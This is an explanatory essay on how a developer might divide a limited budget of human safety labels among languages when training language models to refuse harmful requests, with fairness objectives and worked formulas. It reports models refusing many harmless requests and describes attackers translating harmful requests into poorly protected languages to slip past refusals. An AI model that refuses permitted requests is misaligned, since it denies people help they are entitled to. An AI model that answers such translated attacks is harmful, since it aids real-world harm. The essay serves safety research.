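# Dividing a limited budget of human safety labels among languages in refusal training

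## What is being divided, and why it is scarce

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It relies on people to write harmful prompts, rate the model's replies, choose the better of two replies and check translations. One unit of this work is a safety label. A developer with a fixed budget can buy only so many labels, so it has to choose an allocation, meaning how many to buy in English, Hindi, Yoruba and each other language. Most of the labels bought so far have been in English, although people use the models in many other languages.

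### How refusal training works

A developer first trains a model to predict words across a very large body of writing (pre-training), which teaches it to write fluent text. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Meta described its procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly released models.

The developer first collects adversarial and borderline prompts. Adversarial prompts ask for something harmful, either plainly or in disguise. Borderline prompts resemble harmful ones but should get a helpful answer. One of Meta's examples asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta bought most of this material from vendors who employ human writers, and found that it was prone to errors where the safety policy was subtle.

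Each prompt then needs a target response, the reply the model should give. This is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a useful answer for a borderline one. Meta's annotators wrote responses by hand, following written guidelines. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, also pairs prompts with target responses, using safe responses for safe prompts and refusals for unsafe ones.

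Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make the target response more probable. It minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)$, where $y_+$ is the target response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$.

SFT shows the model only what to write. Preference training adds a contrast with what not to write. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on 12 European languages. Each of their training examples is a triple: a harmful question, a chosen response that refuses, and a rejected response that complies. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, write the quantity that DPO minimises as

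$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_-$ is the rejected response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability, relative to the frozen copy, from the rejected response to the chosen one.

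Developers test a model after training it, then add more data. Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts in rounds, and after each round it tracked how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused without cause.

Human labels can enter at any of these steps, but developers now often use a model instead. Aakanksha and colleagues had people write prompts and GPT-4 choose between the responses. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated both prompts and responses with models, filtered them with safety classifiers, and kept human effort for an audit of 1,200 samples. OpenAI has gone further and also changed the target behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give general, non-operational guidance on some sensitive requests where earlier models either complied in full or refused. A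 judge model given the written safety policy filters the SFT examples. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens replies that score well, the reward for each reply is $r = h \cdot s$, its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is. Much of the human work moves into writing the policy and checking the judge. How much human work this saves outside English presumably depends on how well the judge handles the language.

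### Kinds of safety label

A budget for "5,000 labels in Hindi" could cover several kinds of work. Writing a harmful prompt from scratch requires the most local knowledge. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages, who wrote about 900 prompts in each. The number of prompts understates the work, because the writer also had to supply an English translation of each prompt, name the category of harm, and record whether people everywhere would recognise the harm.

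Checking a translation requires a good command of two languages but less invention than writing new text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that XSafety, a widely used test set, began as 2,800 queries, which its makers extended to ten languages through machine translation and two rounds of professional proofreading. Cohere combined the two kinds of work, according to *Command A* (2025), its report on a model for business use. Its multilingual annotators corrected machine-translated safety prompts until they read naturally, and they also added material to the translated set of harmless prompts that test needless refusal.

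Rating responses is a separate task, and it can take several people to produce one usable label. For *TukaBench* (2026), a test set in six languages that covers African cultural settings, the researchers recruited three native speakers per language who had not worked on the translation. Each rater marked the same 250 model outputs as refused, jailbroken (harmful) or deflected, so each majority label took three judgments. In Amharic, the three raters gave three different answers on 14.4% of the outputs. The researchers connect this rate with the models' poor understanding of Amharic, since ambiguous replies are hard to classify. The problem need not be general to African languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, annotators disagreed about harmful content in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, and agreement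 did not decline steadily from English to the other two.

Labels on harmless prompts seem to be less settled than labels on harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages to check the labels on machine-made prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a softened prompt still read as harmful. A developer may therefore need more raters per label for the harmless prompts used to prevent needless refusals than for plainly harmful prompts.

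These differences affect how useful a label is in other languages. A judgment that a refusal is better than instructions for fraud would plausibly hold in any language, but a corrected Bengali translation is useful mainly in Bengali. A prompt built around a regional slur adds knowledge that English labels would not provide, however many were collected.

### The measures

The harm rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 200 harmful requests in Polish, its harm rate in Polish is 5%. Many papers call this the attack success rate, and Meta calls it the violation rate. A low harm rate does not always mean that a model is safe. In the study of Yoruba and Pidgin, Qwen3 32B had a harm rate of 1% in Yoruba, the lowest of six models. The researchers attribute this to the model hardly understanding the prompts. Someone who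 looked only at the harm rate would conclude that Yoruba needs no labels.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Evaluations have to report it beside the harm rate, because a model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero. Neuwinger and colleagues found this trade-off in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of harmful requests but refused 32% of the harmless requests that resembled them on one test set and 45% on another. Those two refusal figures probably overstate over-refusal, because the study's own experts often doubted the "benign" labels.

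A language is high-resource or low-resource depending on how much text is available for training models. The terms are relative. Krasnodębska and colleagues class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, but Polish has far more text than Yoruba. The categories also don't follow the number of speakers. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers but far less text on the web than Italian.

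Cross-lingual transfer is a change in a model's behaviour in one language caused by training in another. For example, a model trained only in Spanish to stop refusing harmless questions about kitchen knives may also stop refusing them in Portuguese. Portuguese is then a held-out language, one that the developer tests but does not use in the safety training. The dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues released has training prompts in 44 languages and test prompts in 60, so at least 16 languages can serve as held-out ones.

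Aakanksha and colleagues distinguished global harms, which people everywhere recognise, from local harms, which take knowledge of a particular culture or history to see. A request for help with stealing a neighbour's post is a global harm. As an example of a local harm, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, give the word "banana", which in South-East Asia can disparage people of Asian descent whom the speaker thinks too Western. Of the 7,419 prompts that the native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues, 34% concerned local harms. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These figures reflect what the writers chose to write under their instructions, not how often real users make such requests. They still suggest that translated English prompts could miss a substantial part of what native speakers consider harmful.

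### The language gap and the shortage of labels

In 2023 researchers began to report that GPT-4 and ChatGPT refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, cites a harm rate for GPT-4 of 79% in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones. Early ChatGPT scored 99.0 for harmlessness in English and 62.6 in Bengali, in results that Yong and colleagues reprint. Not all later models follow this pattern, and at least one, Llama 3.3 70B, fails most often in English.

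Lemofouet and colleagues list the shortage of native-language preference data and uneven pre-training among the causes of the gap. Uneven pre-training limits what a label budget can achieve. The studies they review found only small gains from safety training in languages where the model had seen little text.

The shortage is easy to document in public data. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 were in English only and ten were in Chinese only. Only six of the 144 consisted of good conversations made specifically for training, and most of the rest were for testing. Research papers also focus mostly on English. Yong and colleagues counted 118 English-only papers on language-model safety at the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences in 2024, and 35 that dealt with any other language.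 Neither count covers developers' private data.

Neuwinger and colleagues list the obstacles to collecting more data. Native speakers willing to do such unpleasant work are slow and costly to recruit, even apart from price differences between languages. Expert human testing is of the highest quality but seldom covers low-resource languages. Machine translation does not supply local context. Models that could generate harmful prompts in bulk often refuse because their developers trained them to. To get around these refusals, the researchers removed the harmful words from each prompt, translated the harmless template that remained, and then filled the gaps in the target language. This produced more than a million prompts, and humans made 600 judgments to check them.

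### The problem in symbols

Number the languages $l = 1, \dots, L$. Let $n_l$ be the number of safety labels that the developer buys in language $l$, $c_l$ the price of one label there, and $B$ the budget. The developer chooses an allocation $n = (n_1, \dots, n_L)$, with no $n_l$ below zero, subject to

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} c_l\, n_l \le B$$

Let $r_l(n)$ be the harm rate in language $l$ after training on that allocation. It depends on the whole list $n$, not just $n_l$, because labels in one language can affect the harm rate in another (transfer). In an invented example, an English label costs 1, a Yoruba label costs 3, and the budget is 12,000. The developer can buy 12,000 English labels, 4,000 Yoruba labels, or a mixture such as 6,000 English and 2,000 Yoruba. With the mixture, the harm rate in Yoruba depends on both the 2,000 Yoruba labels and the 6,000 English ones. If the developer buys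 only English labels, Yoruba becomes a held-out language, but its harm rate may still change.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that a developer cannot study each language separately and compare what extra spending would achieve in each, because safety training transfers between languages, and does so unevenly. Meta's engineers found that the distribution of safety data across languages significantly affected safety. Some languages benefited from training in other languages, while some needed more data of their own.

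The notation treats labels as interchangeable, but a fuller version would give each kind of label its own count and price. It also ignores quality, which Meta found more important than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work on Hindi in which 40,000 filtered training examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Over-refusal needs its own function, $o_l(n)$, with a ceiling, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would count as a perfect solution. $r_l$ is also specific to one model. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety, so an allocation that suits one model may not suit another. No formula gives $r_l$, so to learn its value at a single allocation, a developer has to buy the labels, train the model and test it in every language.

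The label budget determines which allocations are possible, but not which one the developer should prefer when one allocation gives a lower harm rate in Hindi and another gives a lower rate in Yoruba.

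## What to minimise: average harm, the worst-off language, or inequality

Suppose a developer trains the same model under two equally expensive label allocations and tests both versions. Language A has 800 million speakers, B has 150 million and C has 50 million. Plan X puts most of the labels into A and leaves harm rates of 2% in A, 10% in B and 30% in C. Plan Y spreads the labels more evenly and leaves rates of 6%, 9% and 12%, respectively. These figures are invented. To decide which plan is better, the developer needs an objective, which is a rule for combining the three harm rates into one number.

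### Average harm

An average has the form

$$\sum_{l} w_l\, r_l(n), \qquad \sum_l w_l = 1$$

where $w_l$ is the weight of language $l$. In the speaker-weighted average, the weight is the language's share of all speakers. Plan X then scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.6% and plan Y scores 6.75%, so X is better. This objective counts every speaker equally. If people make harmful requests equally often in every language, it also equals the share of all harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Its drawback is that small languages hardly matter. Taking one point off the harm rate in A is worth as much as taking 16 points off in C, so a developer who follows this objective will seldom spend on C unless labels there are unusually effective.

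The unweighted average gives every language the weight $1/L$. Plan X scores 14% and plan Y 9%, so Y is better. This average needs no population figures, and it suits someone who thinks each language community has a claim of its own, whatever its size. But it counts one speaker of C as much as 16 speakers of A. The result also depends on what counts as a language. If the developer tests Egyptian, Moroccan and Gulf Arabic separately, Arabic gets three times the weight of any other language, although neither the model nor the number of speakers has changed.

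Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put the two averages on one scale. They were studying translation, question answering and similar technologies, not safety. Write $s_l$ for the number of speakers of language $l$. The demand for a technology in that language is

$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{s_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} s_k^{\tau}}$$

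Demand is proportional to the number of speakers when $\tau = 1$ and equal across the world's roughly 6,500 languages when $\tau = 0$. Values in between shrink the advantage of large languages without removing it. Blasi and colleagues multiply the demand in each language by the utility $u_l$, the technology's performance as a fraction of the best possible, and sum the products to get a global score, $M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} u_l$. If utility is the safe-response rate, $1 - r_l$, then maximising $M_\tau$ is the same as minimising average harm with weights $d_l^{(\tau)}$.

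For the two plans, $\tau = 0.5$ gives weights of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and Y wins with 7.7% against 8.2%. The order reverses at about $\tau = 0.58$. The developer can't determine by measurement which side of that value is right, because $\tau$ expresses a moral view about people and languages. The choice also has large effects in practice. When Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by how much improving them would add to the global score, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish were near the top at high $\tau$. Populous but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba ranked higher at intermediate values, and languages of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, did so at values near 0. These rankings show where there is most to gain, but not how much of that gain a given amount of money would buy.

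### The worst-off language

The worst-case objective, also called minimax, ignores weights and looks only at the highest harm rate:

$$\min_{n} \; \max_{l} \; r_l(n)$$

Plan Y is better by this standard, because the harm rate in its worst-off language is 12%, against 30% under the other plan. The standard is attractive because it guarantees that the harm rate in any language is no higher than the stated figure, and because a developer cannot improve the score by neglecting a small language.

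Minimising the highest harm rate ignores differences among the other languages, though. Harm rates of 2%, 10% and 30% score the same as 30% in all three languages, so a lack of progress in the worst language can hide progress elsewhere. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports an example with Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali reduced the model's unweighted average harm rate over ten languages from 21.7% to 17.1% on one test set. The rate in Swahili, a held-out language, rose from 94.9% to 96.2%, so by the worst-case measure the model became slightly less safe. On a second test set, the Swahili rate barely changed, at about 97%, while the average again fell. The average also hid a rise in Javanese on the first test set, from 19.7% to 35.9%. Another difficulty with the worst-case objective is that the language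 with the highest observed rate may rank there partly by chance.

Minimising the highest harm rate can also use up nearly the whole label budget for a small gain. This may happen when the model barely understands the language with the highest rate, because refusal training seems to achieve little there. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies this problem in a different setting, where an algorithm gives scarce places, such as medical appointments, to the individuals it predicts are most likely to need them. It compares rules for two groups when the algorithm can identify people in need much better in one group than in the other. Max-min fairness, which maximises the benefit to the group that benefits least, gives most of the places to the group where each place does less good. In extreme cases, that group gets nearly all the places and the total benefit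 approaches zero.

In their simulation, two groups of equal size had the same share of people in need, and there were places for 1% of the population. With no fairness rule, all the places went to the more predictable group and reached 1.6 of every 23 people in need. Max-min fairness gave that group only about a quarter of the places and reached 1.1 of every 23, a loss of roughly 30%. In a second simulation, with places for 15% of the population and different distributions of risk, the loss was about 8%. Perhaps protecting the worst-off causes the largest loss when the budget is smallest, although two simulations that differ in several ways cannot establish this. Unlike a place in these simulations, a label bought for one language can also help another.

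### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness is a compromise between the total and the minimum. It maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the benefits:

$$\max_{n} \; \sum_{l} w_l \log u_l(n)$$

The logarithm makes equal proportional gains count equally. Raising one language's benefit from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising another's from 40 to 80, if the two have the same weight. A benefit near zero lowers the sum sharply, so the rule avoids leaving any language with almost nothing. Bachmat and Livni Navon weight each group by its share of the population, so splitting a group at random into two does not change the answer. With these weights, it doesn't matter whether Arabic is counted as one language or three, as long as its varieties have similar harm rates.

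In their first simulation, proportional fairness divided the places about equally between the groups and reached 1.3 of every 23 people in need, which was between the other two results. They also proved that, for two groups of equal size, it always keeps at least half of the greatest possible total benefit, less an allowance for prediction errors. Max-min fairness has no such guarantee. The proof depends on their setting, and they warn that the loss under proportional fairness can also be unlimited with other kinds of benefit, so a developer dividing labels cannot rely on the guarantee.

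Applying the rule to refusal training also requires defining the benefit. The most obvious choice is the safe-response rate, $1 - r$. With this choice, the rule gives nearly the same result as the speaker-weighted average, because $\log(1 - r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Plan X again scores higher, and language C gets almost no extra protection. The rule has more effect if the benefit is the reduction in harm from training. Suppose the untrained model had a harm rate of 32% in every language. Plan X then reduces harm by 30, 22 and 2 percentage points, and plan Y by 26, 23 and 20. With the same speaker weights, Y now scores slightly higher, because C gets so little under X. This version fails when harm rises in some language, as it did in Javanese, because the benefit is then negative and has no logarithm.

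### A cap on every language

A developer can instead fix a maximum acceptable harm rate, $\kappa$, and minimise average harm among the allocations that respect it:

$$\min_{n} \; \sum_l w_l\, r_l(n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_l(n) \le \kappa \;\text{ for every } l$$

With a cap of 15%, plan Y is acceptable and plan X is not. With a cap of 30%, both are acceptable, and X is better because its average harm is lower. The cap protects speakers of small languages up to a stated point, and the developer can use the remaining labels where they help the most people. Unlike the worst-case objective, it does not require more labels for the worst language once that language meets the cap.

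However, someone has to justify the chosen cap, and a cap can be impossible to meet. Neither X nor Y satisfies a cap of 10%. The lowest cap that the budget can meet is the value that the worst-case objective finds, so a developer would have to estimate that value before promising a strict cap. If the value is 90%, because of a language like Swahili in the Qwen results, any cap that the budget could meet would hardly constrain the other languages. The developer would then need a larger budget or a different method, or would have to state openly that the model does not meet the standard in that language.

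### Inequality and the Gini coefficient

Averages, minima and caps all concern how much harm there is. A person might object to something else in plan X, which is that speakers of C face 15 times the harm rate of speakers of A. Economists often measure such gaps in income with the Gini coefficient. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_L$ that are not all zero, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_{i} x_i}$$

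The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps in score between all pairs of languages and divides the sum by a multiple of the total score. It is 0 when all languages score the same. If one language has the entire total and the rest score 0, it approaches 1 as the number of languages grows.

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed the Gini coefficient for comparing language technology across Indian languages. They rely on six properties from Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a paper on signal processing that borrowed four of them from the study of wealth:

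- Robin Hood: moving some performance from a strong language to a weak one, without reversing their order, lowers inequality.
- Scaling: multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every unequal score lowers inequality.
- Cloning: combining two identical sets of languages changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: inequality grows as one language's score becomes extremely large.
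- Babies: adding a language with a score of zero raises inequality.

Hurley and Rickard compared 15 measures and found that only the Gini coefficient had all six properties. Some of the properties follow from others, since they also proved that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that those two plus Cloning imply Babies. The Gini coefficient may not be the only measure with all six. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the 2009 version of their work found that the pq-mean also had them.

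The properties make sense for a score that people want to be high, such as accuracy, but several become awkward for harm, which people want to be low. Under Rising Tide, a model that becomes ten points more harmful in every language counts as more equal. Under Babies, adding a perfectly safe language to the test makes the result less equal. Under Scaling, halving every harm rate leaves the measured inequality unchanged.

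The developer could avoid this by measuring inequality in safe-response rates instead of harm rates, but the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A plan Z, perhaps with a larger budget, might give harm rates of 1%, 1% and 4%, making it safer than Y in every language.

| Measure | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rates in A, B, C | 2, 10, 30% | 6, 9, 12% | 1, 1, 4% |
| Speaker-weighted average harm | 4.6% | 6.75% | 1.15% |
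| Unweighted average harm | 14% | 9% | 2% |
| Highest harm rate | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Gini of harm rates | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gini of safe-response rates | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

Z is more than twice as unequal as Y by the Gini coefficient of harm rates, because speakers of C face four times the harm rate of speakers of A under Z and only twice the rate under Y. But Z is more equal than Y by the Gini coefficient of safe-response rates, because 96% is very close to 99%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the first depends on the ratio between risks and the second on the ratio between levels of protection.

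Health economists know this problem well, because a survival rate can equally be written as a death rate. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, note that inequality rankings based on attainments, such as survival, may disagree with those based on the corresponding shortfalls. Some economists want measures that treat the two alike, and Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, derived one related to the Gini coefficient. *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* argues that requiring an identical measure for both is too strict, and that the two rankings only need to agree. For the three plans, a simple way to get agreement is to report the average gap between languages in percentage points, without dividing by the total. This gap is the same whether one counts harmful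 or safe responses, and it is smaller under Z than under Y.

No measure of inequality is enough by itself. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's losses across languages. If the same standard were applied to harm, a model with a harm rate of 30% in every language would meet it, and Z would not. A developer could also reach equality by making the model worse in its best languages. For this reason *GlobalBench* (2023), a project that tracks language technology worldwide, reports demand-weighted utility beside the Gini coefficient. Khanuja and colleagues combined the two when they calculated how to divide a labelling budget for another task. They gave equal weight to the gain in the global score and the reduction in Gini. The equal weighting is also a value judgment, and they say that users can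 change it.

*Measure of Morality* (2025) instead multiplies the total score by $1 - \lambda G$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for inequality, and examines which values of $\lambda$ ensure that an improvement for one individual never lowers the combined score. Differentiating with respect to the highest score gives $\lambda \le n/(n-1)$ for $n$ individuals, or at most 1.5 for three languages. Applied to safe-response rates, the product ranks Z first, Y second and X last.

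The result depends on which languages are in the test, whichever formula the developer uses. Khanuja and colleagues report an average Gini of 0.77 when they include all 23 languages, many of which have no test data and apparently count as zero. When they include only the languages with test data, their models' averages range from about 0.04 to 0.10. A developer who tests safety in ten well-served languages could report a similarly reassuring figure.

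### Why over-refusal has to enter

Suppose under plan X the developer makes the model refuse every request in C. The harm rate there falls from 30% to 0%. The speaker-weighted average falls to 3.1%, the unweighted average to 4% and the highest harm rate to 10%. The changed plan beats Y on all three measures, although 50 million people can no longer use the model in their language.

The ceiling on over-refusal, $o_l(n) \le \omega$, therefore has to apply to each language separately. A ceiling on the speaker-weighted average would not be enough, because refusing everything in C would raise that average by at most five points. Another option is to multiply safety by helpfulness, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5, and score each language by $(1 - r_l)(1 - o_l)$.

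Even the over-refusal rate misses some of the loss in helpfulness, because a model can answer a harmless question and still leave out useful detail. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) therefore measured what they call safety cost. They gave harmless but sensitive-sounding requests to four models and to a copy of each with its refusal mechanism removed, then used GPT-5-mini to judge which reply was more helpful. The safety cost in a language is the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins. On two of the three test sets, refusals mostly did not rise much more in other languages than in English, but helpfulness often fell clearly more.

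The same study gives a reason to consider harm and helpfulness together in each language. Many of the non-English results showed both weaker protection and a greater loss of helpfulness than in English, so high over-refusal in a language does not mean that the model is safe in it. In some languages Qwen3-32B appeared to lose little helpfulness, but only because its safeguards often failed to engage, so a small loss is a good result only if the harm rate is also low.

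### Speakers, users or exposure to attack

Speaker numbers are convenient weights because they are public and change slowly, but they are a rough guide to who is affected. Khanuja and colleagues count first-, second- and third-language speakers, which gives Hindi 692 million, so a person who speaks Hindi, Marathi and English is counted three times. Many bilingual people may use a model only in English. Speaker counts also don't capture variation within a language. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering worked about 10% less well for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

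Weighting by actual users would fix some of this, and developers can count requests by language. But if a model works badly in Yoruba, few people will use it in Yoruba, so the language will get a small weight and the model will stay bad. Weights based on forecasts of use under a better model would avoid this circle but require more guesswork. Weighting by revenue would probably be worse for poor countries. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did, so the market already favours languages whose speakers have greater economic output.

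Neither count is quite what matters for harm, since most requests are harmless. Let $a_l$ be the share of all harmful requests that arrive in language $l$. The share that succeeds is then $\sum_l a_l r_l$. If people ask in the language they normally use, $a_l$ may be close to the share of users. Someone who is deliberately looking for a weakness has no reason to do that. They can write a request for a poison recipe in English, translate it into C by machine and translate the answer back. An attacker who knows the harm rates will put every request into the weakest language, and the share that succeeds becomes

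$$\max_{a} \; \sum_l a_l\, r_l(n) = \max_l \; r_l(n)$$

The worst-case objective fits an attacker who knows the success rates and picks the weakest language. Under plan X, this attacker succeeds 30% of the time by using C. Only 5% of speakers use C, but the victims may live anywhere. Plan Y is also safer against an attacker who doesn't know the rates and tries all three languages in turn. If the outcomes in different languages were independent, at least one attempt would succeed 38% of the time under X and 25% under Y. If the same requests tended to succeed in every language, the figures would be nearer to 30% and 12%.

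The argument is strongest for global harms, where the answer is just as dangerous after translation, but it has limits even there. A model that writes C badly may give instructions that don't work, so a high harm rate in C can overstate the danger. Lowering the maximum across languages also gains little if attackers have easier routes than switching language, such as a disguised prompt in English or another company's model with weaker safeguards.

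For local harms, an average weighted by the number of people exposed, with a cap to protect small communities, seems more suitable than the worst case. A slur against a minority in the Philippines does most of its damage among people who understand it, and an attacker gains nothing by requesting it in Swahili. To use both standards, a developer needs separate rates for global and local harms in each language. Every test prompt would have to be labelled global or local, as native speakers did for Aakanksha and colleagues.

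## The best division in theory, and when transfer leaves no single answer

To divide the labels, the developer has to choose an objective and know how quickly the harm rate falls in each language as the number of labels grows. An invented formula for two languages shows how the best division depends on the objective, on transfer and on prices.

### Two languages without transfer

Suppose that labels in one language have no effect on the other, and that the harm rate in language $l$ is

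$$r_l = \frac{a_l}{\sqrt{n_l}}$$

The constant $a_l$ describes how hard it is to make the model safe in language $l$. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the harm rate. Let $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, so language 2 has twice the harm rate of language 1 for the same number of labels, and let the budget buy 1,000 labels at the same price in both languages.

Consider first a developer who wants the lowest sum of the two harm rates, which is also the lowest unweighted average. One more label in language $l$ lowers its harm rate by about $a_l / (2 n_l^{3/2})$. If this gain is larger in language 2, moving a label there from language 1 lowers the sum. The developer can improve no further once the two gains are equal:

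$$\frac{a_1}{2 n_1^{3/2}} = \frac{a_2}{2 n_2^{3/2}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{n_2}{n_1} = \left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^{2/3} = 2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$$

This puts about 387 labels in language 1 and 613 in language 2, with harm rates of 5.1% and 8.1%. The harder language gets more labels but still has the higher harm rate.

For the worst-case objective, the two harm rates must be equal, because otherwise moving a label from the safer language to the other would lower the higher rate. Setting $a_1/\sqrt{n_1} = a_2/\sqrt{n_2}$ gives $n_2/n_1 = (a_2/a_1)^2 = 4$, so the languages get 200 and 800 labels and both have a harm rate of 7.1%. Compared with the first division, the higher rate falls by one percentage point and the average rises by half a point.

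The worst-case division depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If $r_l = a_l n_l^{-p}$, the ratio $n_2/n_1$ is $2^{1/(p+1)}$ for the sum and $2^{1/p}$ for the worst case. When $p$ falls from $1/2$ to $1/4$, so that labels reduce harm more slowly, language 2's allocation rises from 613 labels to 635 under the sum, but from 800 to 941 under the worst case. With $p = 0.1$ the figures are about 650 and 999. A developer who follows the worst-case objective therefore needs a much better estimate of $p$ than one who minimizes the sum.

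### Labels that help both languages

Now let each label in one language be worth $t$ labels in the other, where $t$ is the transfer coefficient. The effective numbers of labels are

$$e_1 = n_1 + t\,n_2, \qquad e_2 = n_2 + t\,n_1$$

and the harm rate is $r_l = a_l/\sqrt{e_l}$. The same reasoning as before gives these divisions of 1,000 labels:

| Transfer coefficient $t$ | Labels in language 2 for the lowest sum | Labels in language 2 for the worst-case objective | Highest harm rate under the worst-case objective | Highest harm rate with every label in language 1 |
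|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 613 | 800 | 7.1% | formula breaks down |
| 0.25 | 689 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 840 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 1 | any number | any number | 6.3% | 6.3% |

In this model, transfer justifies giving more labels to language 2, the harder language, because they also protect language 1, which needs less protection. Under the worst-case objective, language 1 gets no labels of its own once $t$ reaches $(a_1/a_2)^2 = 0.25$. Under the sum objective, this happens at $t = (a_1/a_2)^{2/3}$, or about 0.63.

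The choice of division also matters less as $t$ rises. At $t = 0.5$, putting every label in the wrong language raises the highest harm rate from 6.3% to 8.9%. At $t = 0.9$, that rate stays between 6.3% and 6.7% however the labels are divided, and at $t = 1$ every division is equally good.

### Prices

The developer has a sum of money, not a fixed number of labels. One unit of money buys $1/c_2$ labels in language 2, or $1/c_1$ labels in language 1 that are each worth $t$ labels in language 2. To protect language 2, the developer should therefore buy labels in language 1 whenever

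$$\frac{t}{c_1} > \frac{1}{c_2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t > \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

In the earlier example, the budget was 12,000, an English label cost 1 and a Yoruba label cost 3, so the threshold is one third. If $t = 0.5$, the budget buys 12,000 English labels, which do as much for safety in Yoruba as 6,000 Yoruba labels would, but it buys only 4,000 Yoruba labels. If $t = 0.2$, the English labels do only as much as 2,400 Yoruba labels would, so the developer should buy Yoruba labels.

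Above the threshold, buying only the cheaper English labels gives the lowest harm rate in both Yoruba and English, so the same division is best for the average and the worst case. One can therefore argue for English-only refusal training while giving full weight to Yoruba speakers. But the argument requires an accurate estimate of $t$, and $t$ probably differs between kinds of label. It may be close to zero for local harms, in which case no realistic price difference would justify buying those labels in English.

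### General results on dividing data among groups

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem for groups of patients, customers or images. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on group $g$ as

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ the total number. The first term falls with the group's own data and the second with everyone's data, while the third is error that more data cannot remove. If group $g$ has weight $\gamma_g$ in the average, the best share of the data for it is

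$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_k (\gamma_k \sigma_k^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

With two equally weighted groups, $p = 1/2$, and $\sigma_g^2$ equal to 1 and 2, this reproduces the division into 387 and 613.

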